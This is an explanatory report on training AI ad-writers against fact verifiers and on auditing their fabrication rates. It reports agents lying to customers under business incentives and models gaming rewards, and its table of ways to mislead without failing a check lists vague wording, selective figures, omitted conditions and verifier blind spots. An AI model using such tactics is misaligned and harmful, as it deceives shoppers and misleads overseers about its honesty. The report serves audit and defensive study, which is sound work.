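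When the agent had a business incentive to lie, fine-tuning reduced the share of conversations with a false claim from 51% to 40%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 3 to 18 points. Other methods that rewarded the same outcome produced smaller falls that could be due to chance, as did the same fine-tuning on a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. Training in the opposite direction, on conversations in which the company kept the money, did not clearly increase lying, possibly because only 10% of the original conversations ended that way, which left few examples to learn from.

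The reward in this experiment was based on the system's record of whether the refund went through, not on anyone's judgement of the wording. An advertiser has no equally simple outcome to reward, because sales records don't show whether the pitch was honest.

The researchers also selected training conversations by whether GPT-5.1 had labelled the agent as lying. This had no clear effect on how often the model lied under the incentive, but its lies became more successful. A lie generally counted as successful if the customer didn't detect it and didn't get what they were owed. In conversations without an incentive to lie, the success rate rose from 41% to 77% after training on deceptive conversations and to 76% after training on honest ones.

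Both sets had the same effect, so the cause was probably something they shared and not the honesty of the examples. The estimates are imprecise, with an interval of 11 to 63 points for the larger rise. But the result suggests that when companies train on a verifier's labels, the number of false claims could stay flat or even fall while the remaining ones do more harm.

### Steering a sales agent

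Researchers can also make a model more honest as it runs, without retraining it. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 200 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for a lie and the other for the truth. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and found the direction in which the two sets differed most. Shifting the activations towards the honest side as the model wrote raised its rate of honest answers from 20% to 60%, even though the prompt told it to lie. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 61.3% to 59.7%.

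They then tested this steering on a sales agent that knew a product's benefits and drawbacks. A simulated buyer, who had heard a rumour about one of the drawbacks, asked the agent about it over three rounds. One AI judge compared the agent's statements with the facts and scored its honesty out of 10. Another, which saw only the conversation, scored how well the agent had sold the product. They repeated the test with 20 seller personalities, from one that would "sell at all costs" to one that valued long-term relationships.

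Agents with more honest personalities received lower sales scores, and steering an agent towards honesty lowered its score further. But at a given level of honesty, steered agents generally sold better than agents made that honest by their personality prompt alone. A company that wanted a more honest agent would therefore do better to combine steering and prompting than to rely on the prompt.

A model assigned these scores after reading a conversation, so they don't measure how many real sales the steering would have lost. Steering also requires access to the steered model's internal activations, which companies that rent a closed model usually lack.

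### Passing the check and still misleading

A model trained on a verifier's decisions learns to write what the verifier accepts. Suppose a third pitch for the lamp says that it "helps you drift off naturally", 57 shoppers would buy, and the verifier classifies the phrase as puffery. This pitch beats the honest one under either rule, whatever the penalty. Regulators would probably treat the phrase as a claim about sleep, so the maker would have replaced one unproven claim with another that its software doesn't detect.

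There are several ways to mislead without failing a check:

| Method | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | "Helps you drift off naturally" | Treat every vague benefit as an objective claim |
| True but selective figures | A 37% reduction in one small trial, with no mention of two larger trials that found none | Give the verifier every study of the same effect, and penalise leaving out contrary results |
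| Implied claims | A true line about warm light, beside a photograph of someone asleep | Ask other models or readers what the advertisement promises, and check that |
| Omitted conditions | "Free returns", when the offer covers only unopened boxes | Store the condition with the claim, and reward only texts that state both |
| Phrasing that exploits a blind spot | "Almost twice as bright", when the test found 1.6 times | Check samples with a second verifier that plays no part in training |

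Models already use the first two methods without any training on a verifier. In the main experiment in *Trilemma*, 135 agents tried to keep their employee away from the colleague. Forty-one made false claims, and 66 misled people using only true statements. Only eight of the false claims were outright inventions. A reward that penalised only falsehoods would not have penalised the more common form of deception.

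Models trained on factual rewards can learn to score well without giving better answers. Chen and colleagues found that their proportional reward encouraged irrelevant facts and broad, trivially correct statements. When the verifier rated answers from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in a style that the verifier scored highly. The all-or-nothing reward was less vulnerable to these problems, but when the drift penalty was too weak, the model produced answers so short that they contained almost no information.

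In an extreme case found by Amatya and colleagues, one model had the highest share of supported claims in its biographies, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per biography, compared with the untrained model's 12. With another training method, the reward rose as the model added true statements that did not address the request. A model trained this way might write a lamp advertisement that describes the plug, cable and cardboard box but not the light.

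*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) partly addresses vagueness by including in its reward the share of claims that a judging model classifies as verifiable, so a text full of vague statements scores badly. This measure would need adjusting for advertising, because it would penalize lawful praise such as "the loveliest lamp you will ever own", and a model could raise its score by adding dull specifications. A separate penalty for each vague claim of a benefit would be more precise.

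If the model is rewarded merely for including a claim's condition, it may put the condition at the bottom of the page, where few shoppers look. The reward rule should require the condition to be in the same sentence as the claim or right next to it.

### A second verifier and a marked gap

Testing the model requires a separate verifier, because training teaches the model to avoid only the fabrications that the first verifier catches. If there are 100 kinds of fabrication and the training verifier catches 90, the model gradually stops writing those 90, because they reduce its reward, but keeps writing the other 10. The training verifier then finds no fabrications, so the model wrongly appears to have stopped fabricating. A second verifier that also catches 90% but makes unrelated mistakes would still catch about nine of the 10.

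If the first verifier is a language model, program code would suit the role of second verifier, but the company has to keep the second verifier's verdicts out of training. If engineers try 20 versions of the ad-writing model and always keep the one that the second verifier scores highest, they are indirectly training on its verdicts, and it will gradually lose its value too.

There is some evidence that a second scorer can catch problems the first misses. Amatya and colleagues scored every model's texts with every method's reward. Only two of the five rewards gave their highest scores to texts from the model trained on that reward, and one did so only because the other models' texts failed its formatting check.

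When a brief calls for a statistic or a customer's name that isn't in the evidence on file, the model needs an acceptable alternative to inventing one. For example, it could write "[result of a sleep trial needed]", and the software could hold the advertisement until someone supplied a result or deleted the line.

Training has to reward the model for leaving a gap when the file doesn't support a claim. The company has to set this reward itself, because shoppers never see the unfinished text and their choices can't be used to value it. The reward should be lower than the one for a supported claim, or the model will leave gaps that it could have filled from the file. It should also be higher than the reward for inventing a figure, minus the penalty for doing so.

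Models can learn something similar when answering questions. Chen and colleagues rewarded "I don't know" as much as a correct answer. On a test about little-known facts, the trained model gave that reply to 55% of questions, which it had rarely done before training. When it answered, it was right 40% of the time, up from 22%. It also gave slightly fewer correct answers overall, so it must have withheld a few it could have given. If an advertisement left out a claim in this way, a person could restore it from the file, which is much easier than noticing a plausible invention.

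### What truthfulness costs in persuasion

How many sales a model loses by being honest depends mainly on how good the product is. Among other items, Huan and colleagues asked their agent to sell a helmet that causes severe allergic reactions in over 5% of users and has a fastener that fails more than 30% of the time. An honest seller ought to do badly with it. A lower sales score there shows that the buyer learned something important, and an advertiser that wants to avoid lawsuits shouldn't count it as a loss.

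Ads for a good product may lose little persuasive power by sticking to the evidence. In one weak test, ordering a model to fabricate did not make its political arguments more persuasive. People preferred property listings by Yang's AI Realtor to those by human realtors. The system has one component to pick out credible selling points, another to adapt the text to a buyer's tastes, and a third to keep the facts accurate. The pressure to persuade can then affect which true features a listing mentions. Liu and colleagues reported more clicks and sales from Amazon ads based on live product data, but the gain came from the whole system, so it's unclear how much accuracy contributed.

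The best evidence that this kind of training could reduce conversions still comes from Baidu's ad-writing system, where rewarding quality as well as conversions cut predicted conversions by about two fifths. Baidu did not require claims to be supported by the advertiser's own records. That requirement would probably cut conversions by more, particularly for a product with as little evidence as the lamp.

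None of the experiments described here trained a model to sell to real shoppers while penalising every claim the seller's evidence file did not support. The factual rewards were tested mostly on questions and biographies, and the refund and sales agents dealt with simulated customers. Most of the trained models had about 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the strongest current models have. A larger model might follow the evidence more closely, but it might also be better at finding wording that the verifier accepts.

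## Auditing a system that writes advertisements

A company that trains its model against a verifier can probably show customers a low fabrication rate. But its own software will have measured that rate, on texts that its own staff chose. An outside auditor could check the figure in five steps:

1. Define what counts as one claim and what counts as a fabrication.
2. Draw a random sample of published claims, weighted by how many people saw them.
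3. Give the system test briefs that tempt it to invent.
4. Have people label some of the claims.
5. Report the rates with their uncertainty.

The auditor needs the company's cooperation to see the evidence file and the prompts.

### Drawing the sample

The single objective claim is the most useful unit to count, because the rate of fabrication per text depends heavily on the text's length. Software can split the texts into claims, but any claim it misses cannot enter the sample. The auditor should therefore split a few dozen texts by hand and compare the results with the software's.

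If the evidence file doesn't support a claim, the auditor should ask the company for its source before recording a fabrication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI developers, recommends giving companies a similar chance to correct factual errors. The auditor should count only documents that existed before the advertisement ran.

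Weighting by views matters because platforms show the winning variants far more often than the rest. Suppose ten of the lamp maker's 20,000 variants receive half of all views, and all ten contain the invented 37%. If 2% of the other variants contain a fabrication, fabrications appear in about 2% of all variants but 51% of views. The simplest way to weight the sample is to pick random views from the platform's delivery records, then one random claim from each text. Results from an unweighted sample are also worth reporting, because a court may count each variant as a separate violation however few people saw it.

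### Briefs that tempt the model to invent

Published texts depend on the briefs that the company's staff happened to write. If most of last month's products came with good data, the auditor can learn little from the sample about how the system handles a product like the lamp. The auditor should therefore write new briefs and run them through the whole production system, including any ranking and filtering.

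| Brief for the lamp | Temptation | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the bulb type and wattage, with a request for a persuasive page | Inventing a benefit with a number | A description with no other figures |
| The survey of 48 users, with a request to "lead with the science" | Presenting opinions as proof | No claim about sleep, or a request for a controlled study |
| No customer statements, with a request for "social proof" | Inventing another Dana | A marked gap |
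| A sound trial and real testimonials, with the same requests | Little | Accurate use of the evidence |

The last brief is a control, because a system may do well on the other briefs only by leaving out statistics even when it has good ones. The auditor can also repeat the first three briefs without the persuasive request, to see how much of the fabrication that request causes.

*EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test of retail writing built at the Chinese retailer JD.com, has some criteria that an auditor can use. It checks whether the input supports every claim and number in a text. It also checks whether a model with too little information invents content or does what the task prescribes, such as asking for more. However, the benchmark scores each criterion from 0 to 10 and averages the results. An auditor should count the texts that contain an invention, because an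 average of 9.5 doesn't show how many there are.

Each brief needs many runs because a model's output varies. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* reports repeat runs of part of its customer-service test, KnownLieBench, with three models. Under a business incentive, a model's rate of false claims in one area of customer service differed by 9 percentage points on average between runs, with only eight scored cases per area. Repetition is cheap, since the whole test cost about $12 per model, excluding the cost of running the tested model.

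These results belong in a separate part of the audit report. If the system invents a customer in 60 of 100 requests for social proof, the company has a serious weakness, but the share of its published advertisements with fake customers could be much lower.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor samples 300 published claims and finds no fabrications. If 1% of all claims were fabricated, the chance of such a clean sample would be

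$$0.99^{300} \approx 4.9\%$$

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the fabrication rate is below about 1%. If a sample of $n$ claims contains no fabrications, the upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$, so the auditor would need a sample of about 3,000 such claims to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Even then, up to 80 of the lamp maker's 80,000 claims could be fabricated.

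This arithmetic assumes that the claims are independent, but claims in the same advertisement often share a brief and its errors. If the correlation between them is 0.3, then 300 claims from 75 advertisements carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the limit rises to 1.9%. Sampling only one claim per advertisement avoids this problem.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every fabrication. Takano caught only about 55% of the new unsupported claims in résumés. If reviewers caught the same share of fabrications here, the limit after 300 independent claims would be about 1.8%.

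An automatic check can report no defects when there are many. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate also passed every conversation in a set of 220, although the language model that scored them had flagged a suspected fault in 125. The gate did not use those flags, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

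An auditor should trace what happens to flagged claims, for example by submitting a claim that the verifier rejects and checking whether the system would still publish it.

### Measuring agreement between people

The people who label claims should see the text and the evidence file but not the verifier's verdict, which might sway them. Two people should label each claim independently, and a third should settle disagreements. The auditor can add fabrications to find out how many the labellers miss.

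When fabrications are rare, raw agreement makes labellers look more reliable than they are. Suppose two people label 400 claims and each marks 14 as fabricated, but only eight of these are the same. They still agree on 388 claims, or 97%, mainly because nearly all the claims are sound. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each person had marked 14 claims at random. In this example $p_e$ is 93.2% and kappa is 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

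Kappa can also show whether a language model is fit to judge. KnownLieBench required a kappa of at least 0.70 between a candidate judge and the agreed human labels on two sets of 30 items, and required that people reject no more than 15% of the lies the judge reported. Only two of five models passed. In EcomWriteBench, kappas among the three judging models were between 0.51 and 0.63, on a version of the measure that gives credit for near misses. The models disagreed most on subjective criteria.

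A low kappa between labellers often means the instructions are vague. They might disagree, for example, about whether the survey supports "65% of users sleep better". The auditor should settle that question in writing before anyone labels more claims.

### Correcting the verifier's count

A verifier can check far more claims than people can, but its errors distort the total. Its sensitivity is the share of fabrications that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound claims that it approves. If the auditor knows both, the true rate is

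$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this 1978 correction when a language model does the judging. If a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 6% of claims, the true rate is 0.03/0.87, or about 3.4%. In 1,000 claims, roughly 34 fabrications would produce 31 of the 60 flags, and the 966 sound claims would produce the other 29.

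The answer depends heavily on the specificity. If it were 0.99, the same 6% would imply a true rate of 5.6%. If it were 0.94, every flag could be a false alarm and the true rate would be zero. The formula can give a negative rate, which means either the specificity estimate is wrong or fabrications are too rare for this verifier to measure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula cannot recover the true rate if a gate reports no failures, as in the coffee case.

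Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a limited number of human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to compare reviews of scientific papers, estimated the model's specificity at 0.968 from only 94 labelled pairs. To account for the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly resampled both the papers and the error rates and recalculated the result. An auditor could resample whole advertisements in the same way to keep related claims together.

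The auditor also has to decide which claims people should label. Suppose the verifier has flagged 180 of 3,000 independent claims, or 6%, and the auditor can have people label 400 claims. The first two rows below use Lee and colleagues' formula for the interval.

| Use of the 400 labels | Approximate 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| Measure the verifier's errors on 200 fabricated and 200 sound claims | 0% to 5.9% |
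| Measure them on 40 fabricated and 360 sound claims | 0.9% to 5.6% |
| Ignore the verifier and label 400 random claims, of which 14 prove fabricated | 2.1% to 5.8% |
| Label all 180 flagged claims and 220 approved ones, of which 93 and one prove fabricated | 2.9% to 5.6% |

The second row is better than the first because most published claims are sound, so uncertainty about false alarms matters most. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find the best split. But using people alone works better than either of these designs, because this verifier's false alarms are nearly as common as the fabrications themselves. The last design is the most precise, and it gives the company a list of 94 fabrications to remove. A verifier with fewer false alarms would make the first two designs more attractive, as would labels left over from an earlier audit.

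### A different verifier, and results that expire

The auditor, like the company's own testers, needs a verifier that played no part in training. Otherwise the correction for the verifier's errors can fail. Suppose training removes every fabrication that the company's verifier can detect and leaves 1% of claims fabricated. That verifier now has a sensitivity of zero, so it wrongly flags 3% of sound claims and flags nothing else. An auditor who assumed a sensitivity of 0.90 would calculate a fabrication rate of about zero instead of 1%.

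KnownLieBench acknowledges this limitation in one of its training experiments, where GPT-5.1 both supplied the reward and graded the results. The choice of judge matters even without such training. When Claude Haiku 4.5 regraded conversations that GPT-5.1 had already graded, the rates of false claims changed by about 7 percentage points on average and by up to 16. Part of the difference arose because Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes returned badly formatted answers. The software counted these as "no lie", so an auditor should count failed checks separately.

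An audit result also applies only to the system the auditor tested. An ordinary product update can make a model much less accurate, as GPT-4o's did in the political experiments. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For advertising, the conditions would include the versions of the model, prompt and ranking rule.

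After a change, the company can rerun the test briefs within hours, but collecting a new sample of published claims takes longer. The auditor needs about 2,300 independent claims from before the change and another 2,300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. People should also label some of the new texts, because the verifier may make different mistakes with a new model's writing.

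### A log of every claim

Audits are much easier if the company keeps a log of each claim it publishes. An entry for the lamp might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Uses 8 watts" |
| Source passage | Specification sheet, line 4: "Power: 8 W" |
| Evidence version | Version 3, added on 2 March, with its digital fingerprint |
| Model and prompt | Version numbers of both |
| Verifier's verdict | Supported |
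| Human approval | Product manager, 5 March |
| Dates shown | 9 to 23 March |

The dates in the log would help prove that the company held its evidence and relied on it before publication, as American law and the CAP Code require. A company could backdate its own log, so it should send a fingerprint of each day's entries to an outside party. The log can't prove that the evidence is good enough. An entry for "65% of users sleep better" could be complete and correctly dated even if the survey behind it was weak.

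A log can also be used against the company. Suppose the verifier rejected the 37% line, but a manager approved it anyway and it ran for two weeks. The log entry would help the FTC show that the company knew the claim had no support, and some penalties and refunds depend on what a company knew. The company's lawyers might therefore prefer fewer records.

I think most companies should keep the log anyway, because without one they may struggle to prove that they had evidence in time. A company under an FTC order may have to keep one. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) describes what the three firms in that case must keep for five years: each unique advertisement that makes a claim covered by the order, the material behind the claim, and any evidence that contradicts or qualifies it. They must also keep records that tend to show they broke the order.

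The most damaging entries show that someone ignored a warning. Software can prevent many of these by blocking a rejected claim until someone adds evidence, changes the wording or explains why the verifier was wrong. The explanations matter because many flags are false alarms, and hundreds of unexplained false alarms would look like ignored warnings.

### What existing checks cover

Existing schemes cover only parts of such an audit. Clearcast, which checks British television commercials before broadcast, comes closest to testing the claims themselves. According to its *In-Depth Guide to Ad Clearance*, specialist consultants may review scripts that make scientific claims. Clearcast doesn't accept web links or press releases as evidence. For some simpler claims, its review is closer to a paperwork check, because it accepts a document on the client's headed paper, signed by a senior person.

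The ASA rules against few cleared commercials. It ruled against 15 television advertisements in 2025, equal to 0.03% of those Clearcast had seen in 2024, according to the ASA's *Consistency with Clearance Centres*. The share with a faulty claim could be much higher, since the ASA published only 21 television rulings in 2025. When the ASA and Clearcast disagreed, it was most often because the ASA found an advertisement misleading, and less often because the evidence was weak.

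Clearance takes two to three weeks, and those figures imply that Clearcast reviews about 50,000 commercials a year, so the lamp maker's 20,000 variants would be a large addition. An interview in the trade publication LBB describes a proposed shortcut. Advertisers would declare what differs between variants, image-analysis software would confirm the changes, and people would review only the exceptions. The shortcut would suit variants that only recombine approved claims.

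In September 2026 Clearcast extended its services to online advertising, where clearance is voluntary. Its iClear software checks scripts, images and videos against the CAP Code and explains possible problems. It could presumably flag that "clinically proven" needs proof, but it can't determine from the advertisement whether the proof exists. Clearcast also offers human review through a separate service, allClear, and will support the advertiser's defence if the ASA investigates an advertisement it cleared.

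FTC orders rely more on records, such as the evidence and compliance reports that the FTC requires from Workado. According to CyberScoop, that order requires evidence that is sufficient in light of all the relevant and reliable research, which would rule out selective citation like POM's. But Workado writes its own reports, so an outsider tests its claims only if the FTC decides to check. Under the Cox orders, the FTC can demand records within ten days and pose as a customer.

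Such duties apply only to companies the FTC has already pursued, and the FTC can lift them. Its order against Rytr included record-keeping and reporting duties until the agency set the order aside (Parker Poe, *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI*, 2025).

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records. Certification applies to those processes and not to individual advertising claims, so a company could hold a certificate and still publish the 37% claim about the lamp.

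Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go beyond paperwork when they check AI developers' claims about safety and security. They propose four levels of assurance. The first is a time-limited audit that relies heavily on information from the company, and the fourth could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the third and fourth levels infeasible for now. The second, which gives auditors more access to internal information and relies less on what the company says, would also suit advertising. The auditor would draw the sample directly from delivery records rather than accept one from the marketing department.

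Their safeguards for independence would also apply here. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. The lamp's maker would probably still pay for its own audit, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits.
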